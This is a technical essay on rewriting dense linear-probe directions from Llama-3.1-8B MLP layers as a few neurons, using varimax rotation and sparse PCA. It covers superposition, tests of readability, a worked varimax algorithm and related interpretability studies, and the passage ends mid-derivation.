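# Re-expressing dense probe directions as a few neurons: varimax rotation, sparse PCA and superposition

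## Probe directions, neurons and what counts as readable

A linear probe is a classifier trained on a neural network's internal activations to find out whether, and where, the network represents some property of its input, such as whether a statement is true or a file contains Python code. Training yields a direction, which consists of one weight for each activation the probe reads. Such directions often predict the property well, but they are hard to interpret because they have thousands of weights, almost none of them zero. Statisticians have long had the same problem with principal components and developed two kinds of solution. Factor rotation, best known in the form of varimax, rotates a set of directions so that each has large weights on only a few coordinates. Sparse PCA builds directions from a few coordinates from the start. Whether either method can turn a probe into a short, understandable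 list of neurons depends first on what counts as a neuron and which part of the network the probe is trained on.

### Neurons, output directions and the residual stream

Our example is Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model that Meta released in July 2024. It is a transformer with 32 layers that processes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). For each token, the model keeps a vector of 4,096 numbers called the residual stream, and every layer reads from this vector and adds to it. Within a layer, attention moves information between token positions, and the multilayer perceptron (MLP) processes each token separately. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives the MLP's inner width as 14,336, which is 3.5 times the width of the residual stream.

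Those 14,336 inner numbers are the activations of the layer's neurons. In many models, including the Pythia models that Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) studied in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, a neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes it through a fixed curve that flattens negative values. Llama's neurons multiply two sums instead. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, give the activation of neuron i as

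aᵢ = SiLU(gᵢ · z) × (uᵢ · z),

where z is the vector that enters the MLP from the residual stream, gᵢ and uᵢ are the neuron's two learned weight vectors, and SiLU is a smooth curve that stays close to zero for strongly negative inputs and rises almost in proportion for large positive ones. The second factor can take either sign, so the activation can too. One neuron that Choi and colleagues show has its most negative activations on places in the Pacific Northwest and its most positive ones on phrases such as "east coast". The whole model has 458,752 neurons.

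An output matrix then maps the 14,336 activations back to 4,096 numbers. Each column of the matrix is one neuron's output direction, the vector that the neuron adds to the residual stream per unit of activation. If neuron i has activation aᵢ and output direction dᵢ, the MLP adds a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … to the stream. The 14,336 output directions cannot all be at right angles to one another, because the stream has only 4,096 dimensions.

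### Two places for a probe

A researcher can train a probe on an MLP's hidden activations or on the residual stream, but each probe weight corresponds to a neuron only in the MLP's hidden space. The nonlinearity acts on each hidden activation separately, so rotating the hidden space just before that step would change the network's function. The hidden space therefore has a privileged basis, a coordinate system that the architecture singles out. The rest of the model reads and writes the residual stream through learned weight matrices, so one could rotate the stream, and those matrices to match, without changing the function. The architecture therefore gives no reason to expect a single coordinate of the stream to be meaningful. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, would expect a feature to put about 1/√d of its length on each of d coordinates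 (1/64 in Llama-3.1-8B), although they found that trained models are partly aligned with the axes.

A privileged basis encourages features to align with neurons but does not guarantee it. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much difference a privileged basis makes in Llama-3.1-8B, by looking for small sets of units that account for the model's choice between singular and plural verbs. The sets were about a hundred times smaller when the units were the MLP's hidden activations than when they were coordinates of its output, which has no privileged basis. A short list of residual-stream coordinates therefore explains little, and relating a residual-stream probe to neurons requires using the neurons' output directions.

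### How researchers make a probe

The usual method, as Gurnee and colleagues describe it, starts with text in which some tokens have the property and others don't. The researcher runs the model over the text, records the activation vector a at each labelled token, and fits a weight vector w and an offset b so that the score w · a + b separates the two classes. A very common choice is logistic regression, which turns the score into a probability and adjusts w and b until the probabilities match the training labels as closely as possible. The vector w is the probe direction, and the researcher tests how well it works on held-out examples.

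The counterexamples largely determine what the probe detects. A probe for "politician" may detect people in general if its negative examples are random words, or anything political if they are the names of other people. Interpreting a high score also requires a suitable baseline. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026), which studies how language models handle conflicting instructions, reports a peak probe score of 0.97, but that is just 17 points above a classifier that saw only surface features of the prompts.

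The difference of means, μ₁ − μ₀, is another direction, and it needs no fitting. It is the average activation over the positive examples minus the average over the negative ones, and a threshold halfway between the two projected averages turns it into a classifier. It depends only on the class averages, as *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) points out, whereas logistic regression can also use the way individual examples scatter. Fisher's linear discriminant uses the scatter too, but has a closed formula, Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀), where Σ is the within-class covariance, which measures how strongly each pair of neurons varies together. According to *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026), logistic regression shares this direction in the limit of unlimited data if both classes are Gaussian with the same covariance. When there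 are fewer examples than dimensions and a plane can separate the classes, a nearly unpenalised logistic probe tends instead towards the direction with the widest margin.

The correction by Σ can give a large weight to a neuron that has nothing to do with the property. Suppose neuron A carries the property plus some noise, and neuron B carries only nearly the same noise. The difference of means puts all its weight on A. The discriminant subtracts B from A to cancel most of the noise, so it gives B almost as much weight as A. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) calls a linear probe a filter, the direction from which one can most easily read the concept, and the difference of means a pattern, the direction in which activations move when the concept changes. Reducing a filter and a pattern to a few neurons each can produce different lists, and a person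 who assumes the neurons on the filter's list are "about" the concept will sometimes be wrong.

### Why the directions come out dense

None of these methods pushes entries to zero. A difference of means has a zero entry only where a neuron's two averages agree exactly, which practically never happens in a finite sample of real-valued activations. The accidental differences are small, but they add up across many neurons. Suppose a layer has 14,336 neurons with a variance of one, only ten of them truly differ between the classes, by one unit each, and the averages are estimated from 1,000 examples per class. The ten real differences contribute 10 to the squared length of the estimated direction, while sampling error contributes about 2/1,000 per neuron, or almost 29 in total. Roughly three-quarters of the squared length is therefore noise, even though the true direction involves only ten neurons.

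Fisher's discriminant can spread the weight further, because the inverse covariance matrix Σ⁻¹ mixes each neuron's mean difference with those of the neurons it covaries with. Logistic regression usually includes a ridge penalty, which shrinks weights without setting them to zero. A lasso penalty, on the sum of the absolute weights, sets some of them exactly to zero, as Park, Ceulemans and Van Deun (2023) explain in *A critical assessment of sparse PCA (research)*.

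The amount of noise in real probe directions varies widely. *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* (2026) fits directions on two halves of the same data and measures the cosine between them. For English text, using last-token activations from a model labelled E2B, the cosine was 0.858 for the difference of means and 0.516 for the weights of a logistic probe. For Yoruba, the figures were 0.105 and −0.016, so the two logistic probes were almost orthogonal. The experiment used one fixed penalty and did not choose the layer for the probe's stability, so logistic regression might do better with tuning. Still, many of the individual weights in such a probe are too noisy to interpret.

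Some of the density may be real, since a model can spread a property over many neurons, and then any short list will lose something. The practical cost of leaving the direction dense shows most clearly in steering, where researchers add a direction to the activations in order to change the model's behaviour. Such interventions change thousands of neurons at once, as Ernst, Linhardt and colleagues (2026) observe in *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models*, and someone still has to sort the relevant neurons from the rest. (Their neurons are coordinates of attention-head outputs, but the difficulty is the same in an MLP.)

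### Principal components, loadings and scores

Principal component analysis, or PCA, finds directions without labels. It starts with a table X of activations, with one row per input, one column per neuron, and each column's mean subtracted. The first principal component is the unit vector v for which the values Xv have the largest variance. Each later component gives the largest variance among the unit vectors at right angles to all the earlier ones. The entries of v are the loadings, one per neuron, and the values Xv are the scores, one per input. Park and colleagues distinguish the weights used to compute the scores from the loadings used to reconstruct the data from those scores. The weights and loadings are the same in ordinary PCA but differ in sparse PCA, so it matters there which set contains the zeros.

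Principal components are dense too, with many nonzero weights that people find hard to interpret. *Unsupervised machine learning for exploratory data analysis in imaging mass spectrometry* attributes both the density and the difficulty to PCA's aim of fitting as much information as possible into as few components as possible. A probe direction has the same form as a component, with a coefficient for each neuron and a score for each input, so statistical tools built for components can at least be applied to probes.

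### Neurons with more than one meaning

A short list of neurons helps only if each neuron can be interpreted. A neuron that responds to several unrelated features, such as a place name and a piece of computer syntax, is polysemantic. The leading explanation is superposition, in which the model stores more features than it has dimensions, so their directions cannot all be orthogonal. Gurnee and colleagues found evidence of superposition in early layers, where several neurons, each responding to many unrelated phrases, jointly detect a compound such as "social security". A neuron can also look polysemantic without superposition, if the model has enough dimensions for all its features but their axes don't line up with the neurons. In that case a rotation could in principle find the features' axes, but under superposition there are too few axes for every feature to have its own.

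In *NeuronScope*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) counted an average of 4.5 to 5.5 distinct meanings per neuron in Llama-3.1-8B, depending on the layer. The same method gave 2.2 to 2.5 in Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B. They examined the 200 most frequently active neurons in each of four layers, which are not typical neurons, and some of the meanings they counted separately are closely related. For example, the three they report for one neuron in layer 5 all concern odd spelling: altered words, irregular strings of letters, and unbroken runs of vowels or consonants. The count is therefore better evidence that neurons need more than one description than that they mix five unrelated meanings.

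### Three tests of readability

A re-expression of a probe direction counts as readable here if it passes three tests: concentration, labelling and fidelity.

A direction is concentrated if a few units, either neurons or groups of neurons, hold most of its squared length. The squared entries of a unit vector add up to one, so each is that neuron's share of the total. For comparison, a random direction in 14,336 dimensions needs about 1,800 neurons to make up half of its squared length and about 6,400 to make up nine-tenths. A direction that needs only thirty neurons for nine-tenths is far more concentrated.

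Labelling tests whether a person or a model can describe each unit, or each group, from the inputs that activate it. Automatic labelling goes back to OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, which used GPT-4 to write and score explanations of every neuron in GPT-2. Choi and colleagues show a language model 10 to 20 excerpts on which a neuron is most active and have it propose descriptions. A second model then uses only the description to predict the neuron's activations on other excerpts, and the description's score is the correlation between the predicted and true activations. They treat the positive and negative extremes separately. The method's weakness is that it relies on these extremes. As they note, neurons that matter for a behaviour are sometimes active well below their maximum, where the label may not hold.

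Fidelity asks whether the short version still does what the original did. For predictions this means comparing both on the same held-out examples. For effects on the model's behaviour, Arora and colleagues use a ratio that carries over well:

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅)).

Here m measures a behaviour, such as the model's preference for "are" over "is". M is the intact model, C is the model with all but the selected units fixed at their average activation, and ∅ is the model with every unit fixed this way. A value of 1 means the selected units fully reproduce the behaviour.

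A direction's accuracy as a probe and its effect on the model need to be checked separately. Sadeghi and Becker tested a series of directions, running from a regularised discriminant to the difference of means, in the residual streams of three models, and compared them at an equal side effect on unrelated text. For truthfulness and sentiment, the best direction for reading the concept was not the best one for steering. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the best steering directions were at least as close to the difference of means as the best probes were. A short list of neurons that preserves a probe's accuracy may therefore be a poor way to steer the model.

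A direction can also be concentrated in a few neurons and still fail every other test. Suppose 1,002 independent neurons carry information about a property, and the average activation of each differs by 0.1 between two equally common classes. A thousand of them have a variance of 1, and the other two have a variance of 1/60. For independent neurons, Fisher's discriminant sets each weight to the mean difference divided by the variance, so each of the thousand gets a weight of 0.1 and each of the two gets a weight of 6. The squared weights add up to 10 for the thousand and 72 for the pair, so two neurons hold 88% of the squared length. But if the activations are Gaussian, the full probe classifies 95% of inputs correctly and the two-neuron version only 71%, because a large weight on a neuron whose activation barely varies adds little to the score. These figures would be the same if one of the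 pair fired on surnames and recipe quantities, and the other on closing brackets and weather reports. Multiplying each weight by its neuron's standard deviation before squaring lowers the pair's share to 11%, which better reflects what the two contribute, but this correction relies on the neurons being independent and doesn't show whether either neuron has a clear label.

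## How varimax rotates a set of directions towards few neurons

Factor analysis accounts for many correlated measurements with a few unobserved factors. Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, applied it to the scores of 60 language models on 44 benchmarks and kept eight factors, which they named after the benchmarks with the largest loadings. Peeters (2026), in *Perspectives on Latent Factor Indeterminacy and its Implications for Data Representation*, gives the standard model, which in slightly different notation is

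x = Λf + e.

Here x holds the p measurements, f holds the k factors, Λ is a p × k matrix of loadings, and e is the variation specific to each measurement. If the factors are uncorrelated and have unit variance, the model gives x the covariance ΛΛᵀ + Ψ, where Ψ is the diagonal matrix of e's variances.

The loadings affect this covariance only through the product ΛΛᵀ, which does not determine them fully. For any k × k orthogonal matrix R (RRᵀ = I), the loadings ΛR have the same product, because (ΛR)(ΛR)ᵀ = ΛΛᵀ, and they fit the data equally well with the factors Rᵀf. The number of free angles is one for two factors and 45 for ten. If the factors are Gaussian, no amount of data can determine these angles. Rohe and Zeng (2020), in *Vintage Factor Analysis with Varimax Performs Statistical Inference*, write that textbooks have long presented this ambiguity as an objection to interpreting rotated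 factors, while also reporting that rotation often makes factors easier to interpret. Their answer relies on non-Gaussian factors and connects varimax to ICA, a method for rotating scores that the next section covers.

Rotating a set of probe directions doesn't change what a linear readout can predict from them, so one can choose the rotation purely to make the axes easier to read. Suppose the columns of a p × k matrix V are k directions over p neurons, and a linear readout combines their k scores with weights c. For any k × k rotation matrix R, replacing V by VR and c by Rᵀc leaves every prediction unchanged, since VRRᵀc = Vc. Lenartowicz and Plisiecki (2026), in *Cheap and Powerful Tests for Supervised Subspaces*, prove the corresponding result for readouts refitted by least squares after the rotation. It also holds for a ridge penalty that treats all axes alike, but not for a lasso, whose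 solution depends on the choice of axes.

### Simple structure and Kaiser's criterion

The psychologist Louis Leon Thurstone wanted most measurements to have zero loading on each factor. *An Overview of Analytic Rotation in Exploratory Factor Analysis* (Browne, 2001) lists the five rules for "simple structure" that he published in 1947. Every row of the loading matrix should contain at least one zero, and every column at least k zeros. For any two columns, several rows should have a zero in one but not the other, few rows should have nonzero entries in both, and, if there are four or more factors, several rows should have zeros in both. If the rows are neurons, these rules describe axes that each leave out many neurons and share few.

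People at first rotated by hand, which took weeks or months and left room for their own expectations about the answer. In 1953 and 1954 four authors independently proposed formulas that turned out to give the same rotation, now known as quartimax. It maximises the sum of the fourth powers of all the loadings. The journal Psychometrika, in a retrospective on Henry Kaiser's 1958 paper, explains what Kaiser disliked about it. Quartimax simplifies each row, but every row can have its large loading in the same column, so it often produces one general factor that involves nearly every measurement. Kaiser proposed looking at the columns instead. His varimax criterion is the variance of the squared loadings within each column, summed over the columns:

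V(L) = Σⱼ [ (1/p) Σᵢ lᵢⱼ⁴ − ( (1/p) Σᵢ lᵢⱼ² )² ],

where L is the rotated matrix, i runs over the p neurons and j over the k directions. A column whose entries all have the same size contributes zero. A column with a few large entries and many tiny ones contributes a lot.

The formula is simpler if the columns are orthonormal (of unit length and at right angles to one another). The squared entries of each column then add up to one before and after the rotation, so the second term is constant, as Rohe and Zeng note, and varimax just maximises the sum of fourth powers. For a single column, this sum ranges from 1/p, when all p neurons have equal weight, to 1, when one neuron has all the weight. If m neurons have equal weight and the rest have none, the sum is 1/m, so its reciprocal is a rough count of the neurons in a direction.

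Kaiser also recommended rescaling each row to unit length before rotating, so that measurements with large loadings would not dominate the result. This suits a battery of psychological tests but is risky for neurons. If 100 of 14,336 neurons hold nine-tenths of the squared length of a set of probe directions, rescaling raises the share of the other 14,236 from one-tenth to more than 99%. In a noisy probe, many of those neurons' rows contain little besides sampling error. R's varimax function rescales by default, so anyone who uses it on probes should at least compare the result with the option turned off.

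### The algorithm

Kaiser's procedure rotates two axes at a time within the plane they span. *New Approach to Clustering Random Attributes* (2024) describes the same procedure, including the rescaling and the rule of skipping any plane where rotation brings no gain.

1. Find an orthonormal basis for the span of the directions, and put its vectors in the columns of a p × k matrix. This step is necessary because probe directions are rarely at right angles to one another.
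2. Take two columns, x and y. For each neuron compute uᵢ = xᵢ² − yᵢ² and vᵢ = 2xᵢyᵢ. Then compute C = Σᵢ(uᵢ² − vᵢ²) and D = 2Σᵢuᵢvᵢ.
3. Measure the angle of the point (C, D) from the positive horizontal axis and divide it by four to get φ. Replace x by x cos φ + y sin φ, and y by y cos φ − x sin φ. If φ is zero, leave the pair alone.
4. Do the same for every other pair of columns, and repeat the whole round until no pair raises the criterion noticeably.

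The angle in step 3 is the best one for its plane, because the sum of fourth powers in the two columns equals a constant plus a quarter of C cos 4φ + D sin 4φ. With rescaled rows, or columns that are not orthonormal, the second term of Kaiser's formula matters again. One then subtracts (A² − B²)/p from C and 2AB/p from D, where A is the sum of the uᵢ and B the sum of the vᵢ. (Rescaled rows also need their original lengths back at the end.)

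Ten directions form 45 pairs, and processing each pair takes only a few operations per neuron, so the procedure needs little compute even for a wide MLP layer. It can stop at a local maximum, where rotating any single pair brings no improvement although a better overall rotation exists. To reduce this risk, users typically start from several random rotations and keep the best result.

### A worked example with four neurons

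Take two sparse axes over four neurons, a = (0.8, 0.6, 0, 0) and b = (0, 0, 0.6, 0.8). Mixing them at 45 degrees gives (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2, both of which involve all four neurons. Varimax receives only the two mixtures. They have entries of the same size at every neuron, so every uᵢ is zero. The vᵢ are 0.64, 0.36, −0.36 and −0.64, which makes C = −1.078 and D = 0. The point (−1.078, 0) lies at 180 degrees, so φ is 45 degrees, and a single turn recovers the sparse axes. (The procedure actually returns −b in place of b, since the sign of an axis is arbitrary.)

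| | Mixture 1 | Mixture 2 | Rotated 1 | Rotated 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | 0.566 | 0.566 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Neuron 2 | 0.424 | 0.424 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Neuron 3 | 0.424 | −0.424 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Neuron 4 | 0.566 | −0.566 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Sum of fourth powers | 0.270 | 0.270 | 0.539 | 0.539 |

The criterion doubles, from 0.539 for the two mixtures together to 1.078 for the two sparse axes.

Suppose the first mixture was a probe for some property. The rotation changes the axes but not the probe, which is still the same vector with the same four nonzero weights. One can now write it as 0.707a + 0.707b, a sum of two groups of two neurons each. If a person can label both groups, the labels give some information about what the probe detects, but the probe still depends on all four neurons. Likewise, a probe that is a sum of ten groups of thirty neurons still depends on 300 neurons after a perfect rotation.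 One can replace it with a vector that uses far fewer neurons only if it happens to lie close to one of the new axes.

Varimax succeeded here because each neuron belonged to just one axis. A rotation doesn't change the length of a row, and for a row of fixed length the sum of fourth powers is largest when only one entry is nonzero. A basis with one nonzero entry in each row therefore reaches the maximum over all rotations, and any other basis that reaches it differs only in the sign or order of its axes. In *Causal Representation Learning in Temporal Data via Single-Parent Decoding*, Brouillard, Lachapelle and colleagues (2024) base a method for climate data on the same condition, in which each place on the map belongs to one region. They prove that the condition is enough to identify the hidden variables, up to their order and a separate transformation of each, but warn that it may not suit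 some data, such as images.

Varimax can fail when measurements depend on several factors at once. In a well-known example, Thurstone computed 26 measurements from three properties of thirty imaginary boxes. Only three of the measurements depend on a single property. Thurstone recovered the three properties by hand, using what he knew about the boxes, but Browne reports that varimax does not find them. Browne attributes the failure to the measurements that mix properties. A polysemantic neuron that contributes to several axes would cause the same problem.

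### Quartimax, Crawford-Ferguson and oblique rotation

In 1970 Crawford and Ferguson placed quartimax and varimax in one family. Its members minimise a weighted sum of two penalties, one for rows with several large loadings and one for columns with several. The weight on the column penalty is 0 for quartimax and 1/p for varimax. But when the columns are orthonormal and the rows unscaled, as for probes prepared as in step 1, each penalty equals a constant minus the sum of fourth powers, so every member of the family gives the same rotation. Allowing the factors to be correlated makes more difference, because these oblique rotations have fewer constraints and can usually reach a simpler pattern. Browne considers them more appropriate in most practical situations. The popular promax method starts from a varimax solution, raises its loadings to a power so that small ones shrink towards zero,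 and uses the result as a target. It then looks for the oblique axes closest to the target by sum of squared differences, as SAS's *Simplicity Functions for Rotations* explains. The user has to choose the power, and Browne notes that this choice noticeably affects the quality of the solution.

### A single probe has nothing to rotate with

With a single direction (k = 1), the only orthogonal matrices R are the numbers 1 and −1, so varimax can flip the direction's sign but can't make it sparser. A researcher with one truthfulness probe therefore has to add other directions, such as probes for related properties or the leading principal components of the activations. Rotating the probe together with nine principal components yields ten axes, and the probe is a weighted sum of them, but adding a different set of nine directions would generally produce different axes and a different sum. The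 researcher can't tell from the probe alone which set is right.

One way to avoid arbitrary companion directions is to derive the set from the data behind the probe. Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026) do this for the difference of means in *Disentangling Steering Vectors*. They match each activation from the positive examples with the most similar activation from the negative ones and subtract, which gives thousands of difference vectors instead of one. They then train a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rebuild each vector from a few entries of a dictionary. They found components related to refusal in a direction that pushes models towards unsafe answers, and removing those components changed the models' behaviour in a targeted way. PCA followed by varimax could also start from such difference vectors, but the ones in this paper come from the output of whole transformer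 layers, where the coordinates are not neurons.

But a large set of vectors may span only a few useful dimensions. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) applied PCA to sets of optimised steering vectors in Gemma-2B-IT, a small language model from Google. On average across 2,451 such analyses covering 99 concepts, the first component explained 79% of the variance and the first three together explained 95%. With a set like this, varimax can rotate within only about three useful dimensions.

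### How many zeros a rotation can produce

Every rotated axis is a combination Vc of the original columns, where c holds k coefficients. Requiring a zero at a particular neuron puts one linear equation on c. With k − 1 such equations there is still a nonzero solution, but with k of them the only solution is c = 0, unless the rows of V for those k neurons are linearly dependent. In a generic subspace, where no such dependence occurs, a nonzero vector therefore has at most k − 1 zeros. For ten generic directions over the 14,336 neurons of a Llama-3.1-8B layer, any rotated axis has at most nine zeros, which leaves at least 14,327 neurons with nonzero weights.

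The number of zeros per axis is lower still when a whole set of axes is rotated together. An orthogonal rotation of ten directions has 45 free angles, so it can generically impose about 45 zeros on a matrix of 143,360 entries. Thurstone's second rule requires k zeros in every column, one more than a rotation can arrange in a generic subspace, so a matrix that satisfies the rule has some structure that does not come from the rotation. Browne, citing Yates, presents the extra zeros as a way to make the solution more stable.

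Sampling noise rules out exact zeros in estimated probe directions anyway, so it is more useful to ask whether rotation can concentrate the axes on a few neurons. The squared length of each neuron's row in an orthonormal basis V gives a partial answer without running varimax. It is the largest share of squared length that any unit vector in the subspace can place on that neuron. These values do not change under rotation and add up to k, the dimension of the subspace, so in a ten-dimensional subspace of 14,336 neurons they average 10/14,336, or 0.07%.

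Suppose a researcher wants ten axes that each have nine-tenths of their squared length on thirty neurons. That makes at most 300 neurons in total, and their row values must add up to at least 9 out of the total of 10. If the 300 largest row values add up to only 4, no orthogonal rotation will produce such axes, so trying more random starts won't help. A total above 9 does not guarantee success, since each axis might still need all 300 neurons.

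### When a sparse result means nothing

Increasing the number of directions eventually makes sparse axes appear whatever the data are. Take the extreme case k = p, for example all 14,336 principal components of a layer with that many neurons. Their loadings form a square orthogonal matrix V, and the choice R = Vᵀ turns it into the identity matrix. Each column then has a single entry of 1, and the sum of fourth powers reaches p, its highest possible value. Varimax, run to its true maximum, hands back the individual neurons. The rotated matrix looks perfectly simple, but a probe written in the new axes has exactly the weights it started with. (The argument needs orthonormal columns. Factor analysts often multiply each component's loadings by its standard deviation first, and then the solution does depend on the data.)

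The effect begins well before k reaches p. With 7,168 directions, half the number of neurons, the row values average one half. For a typical neuron, the subspace then contains a direction with about half its squared length on that neuron alone, even if the subspace is random. To test the probes fairly, a researcher would therefore rotate random subspaces of the same dimension with the same procedure and check whether the probes give a clearly higher sum of fourth powers.

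### Which sets could have a sparse basis

Rohe and Zeng note that modern sparse PCA assumes the principal components have few nonzero loadings, while varimax requires only that the subspace they span has a sparse basis. Each component can be dense. The subspace spanned by dense probes can therefore still have sparse axes, provided that the probes are different mixtures of the same small groups of neurons.

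There must also be enough probes. Suppose a layer has ten separate groups of thirty neurons, and each of 200 probes combines all ten groups in its own proportions. Every probe involves 300 neurons, but together the probes span only ten dimensions, and varimax can recover the ten groups. With only five of those probes, the zero-counting argument applies to groups instead of neurons. Unless the proportions are special, every direction in the five-dimensional span involves at least six of the ten groups, so rotation cannot isolate any group.

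*Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (2025) assumes groups of this kind in MLP layers. It factorises a layer's activations into sparse combinations of neurons that tend to be active together, and treats each combination as a feature. The method favours sparse combinations, so their sparsity is not independent evidence that a set of probes has a sparse basis. But the work suggests looking for such a basis among probes whose properties might depend on the same features.

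Persona vectors are a plausible candidate for varimax rotation. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) asked three language models to play 275 characters, such as an editor, a jester and a hive, with 1,200 responses for each. For each character, they averaged the activations over response tokens, separately for responses that adopted the character fully and those that did so partly. They subtracted the overall mean from the resulting role vectors and ran PCA on them. They repeated the procedure for 240 traits, such as "calm" and "flippant", using the difference in activations between responses that showed a trait and responses that avoided it.

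| Model | Role vectors | Components for 70% of variance, roles | Components for 70% of variance, traits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 448 | 4 | 4 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 463 | 8 | 4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 377 | 19 | 7 |

Varimax needs many vectors in few dimensions, and there are hundreds here. Averaging over many responses should also reduce the noise. The first role component runs from fantastical characters to roles like reviewer and consultant, and it is very similar across the three models, with correlations above 0.92 between its role loadings. A rotation could improve the later components, which Lu and colleagues found harder to describe and often labeled with question marks. PCA picks its axes for variance, so there's no particular reason for the third or fourth one to match a single human concept.

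However, these are residual-stream vectors from the middle of each model, so their coordinates are not neurons. A proper test would record the MLP's hidden activations on the same responses and compute the role vectors from those. A subspace with few dimensions also doesn't necessarily involve few neurons. If Gemma's four-dimensional subspace were generic, each axis could have at most three zeros, even if the axes clearly separated roles such as bard and engineer. The row check described above would show within minutes whether the subspace is generic.

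Emotion vectors are a second candidate for rotation, and the reason to rotate them is more specific. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) ran PCA on vectors for 171 emotions at layer 31 of a Gemma model. The first component explained 26.7% of the variance and ordered the emotions from cheerful to terrified. The second and third explained 13.4% and 11.6%. When two components have nearly the same variance, small changes in the data can rotate them substantially within the plane they span, so their exact directions mean little. The study being replicated found arousal mixed across the same two components, to a degree that varied by layer. A second criterion such as varimax could pick more stable axes in that plane, but it is again unknown whether those axes would involve only a few neurons.

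### What researchers have tested so far

A search of arXiv in December 2026 found no study that applies varimax to the neuron loadings of a set of language-model probes. The search did not cover forums or the wider web, where some interpretability results appear first. The argument for using varimax on probes therefore relies on the mathematics and related experiments.

*Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) introduces ROTATE, a method that, unlike varimax, works on one vector at a time. It learns rotations of a neuron's weight vector that give the vector's projections onto the model's vocabulary a high kurtosis, so that a few words stand out strongly. These rotations change the vector's direction, though a penalty keeps the result close to the original. Applying the same approach to a probe would therefore change its predictions, whereas varimax leaves them intact.

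Lenartowicz and Plisiecki's work is the closest to applying varimax to a set of probes. They predicted human ratings of valence, arousal and dominance from word embeddings in English and Polish, and of valence and arousal in Spanish. They used partial least squares, which extracts directions whose scores covary strongly with the ratings. For each of the eight combinations of language and rating, they kept three directions, which together explained 35% to 65% of the variance in cross-validation. They then applied varimax to a matrix with one row per word, rather than one per embedding coordinate, to make the axes sparse over words. In all eight cases, the first rotated axis was the familiar emotional direction. At least one other axis separated technical words such as "industrial" and "metal" from emotional ones such as "blessings" and "compassion".

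Lenartowicz and Plisiecki's results are encouraging for readability, but words are much easier to read than neurons. They limit interpretation of the rotated axes to cases where a person can understand each feature on its own, and advise against this kind of rotation for brain-scan voxels or spectral wavelengths. They did not run their tests on probes of deep networks. They also note that a significance test for the whole set does not show whether any individual rotated axis is significant.

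In a simulation, they planted a second direction in the data that improved prediction by correcting the first, and checked whether varimax would recover it. The second rotated axis had a cosine of only 0.04 to 0.29 with the planted direction, although its scores correlated with the outcome at 0.19 to 0.35. Likewise, with probes, a rotated axis might predict the property and look interpretable without matching any separate feature of the model.

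## Rotating for sparsity over inputs, and what it has found in trained models

Lenartowicz and Plisiecki applied varimax to a table with one row per word, and the larger studies of rotation in trained networks also use one row per input. The arithmetic is the same as when the rows are neurons, but varimax now rotates toward components with large scores on a few inputs and near-zero scores on the rest.

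A singular value decomposition approximates the centred table of activations as X ≈ UDVᵀ. The columns of V are the loadings of the principal components, the columns of U are their scores rescaled to unit length, and the diagonal matrix D holds the size of each component. A researcher can rotate V, U or both, but the rotation that makes V sparse usually isn't the one that makes U sparse.

Suppose a layer has four neurons and two rare features that never occur together, each present on 1% of inputs. Feature A adds (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) to the activations, and feature B adds (0.5, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5). The two kinds of rotation give different axes for the plane spanned by these two vectors.

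| Axis | Weights on neurons 1 to 4 | Score with only A present | Score with only B present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated scores, 1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Rotated scores, 2 | 0.5, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Rotated loadings, 1 | 0.707, 0, 0.707, 0 | 0.707 | 0.707 |
| Rotated loadings, 2 | 0, 0.707, 0, 0.707 | 0.707 | −0.707 |

Moving from the upper pair of axes to the lower pair doubles the sum of fourth powers over neurons and halves the sum over inputs. Rotating the loadings therefore favours the lower axes, which need only two neurons each. But each lower axis responds to both features, so a person who looked at the top inputs for the third axis would find two unrelated groups. Rotating the scores favours the upper axes, which are easier to label because each responds to only one feature, though they put weight on every neuron.

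Rohe and Zeng compute both rotations. They approximate the table as ZBYᵀ, where Z holds the rotated scores, Y holds the rotated loadings, and the k × k matrix B records how strongly each input pattern is associated with each group of neurons. If B has a single large entry in every row and column, each pattern has its own group of neurons, and the same rotation serves both goals. In the four-neuron example, all the entries of B have the same size, which is the furthest B can be from that case. Computing B takes little computation and is a sensible first check for anyone who hopes to get both readable components and short lists of neurons.

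### When the data determine the rotation

The fit alone cannot identify a single rotation, but Rohe and Zeng prove that the shape of the scores' distribution can. They assume that the inputs are independent draws and that the k factors are mutually independent, have equal variance, and each have a kurtosis above 3, meaning heavier tails than a Gaussian. With unlimited data, the rotation that maximises the varimax criterion then recovers the original factors up to order and sign. A second theorem extends the result to large, noisy tables under further conditions on the tails.

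A formula from Han and Zhang (2022), in *Discussion of "Vintage factor analysis with Varimax performs statistical inference"*, makes the reason easy to see. Take factors with mean zero, variance one and kurtosis κ, and an axis that mixes them with weights a₁, …, aₖ whose squares add up to one. The expected fourth power of the score on that axis is

3 + (κ − 3)(a₁⁴ + … + aₖ⁴).

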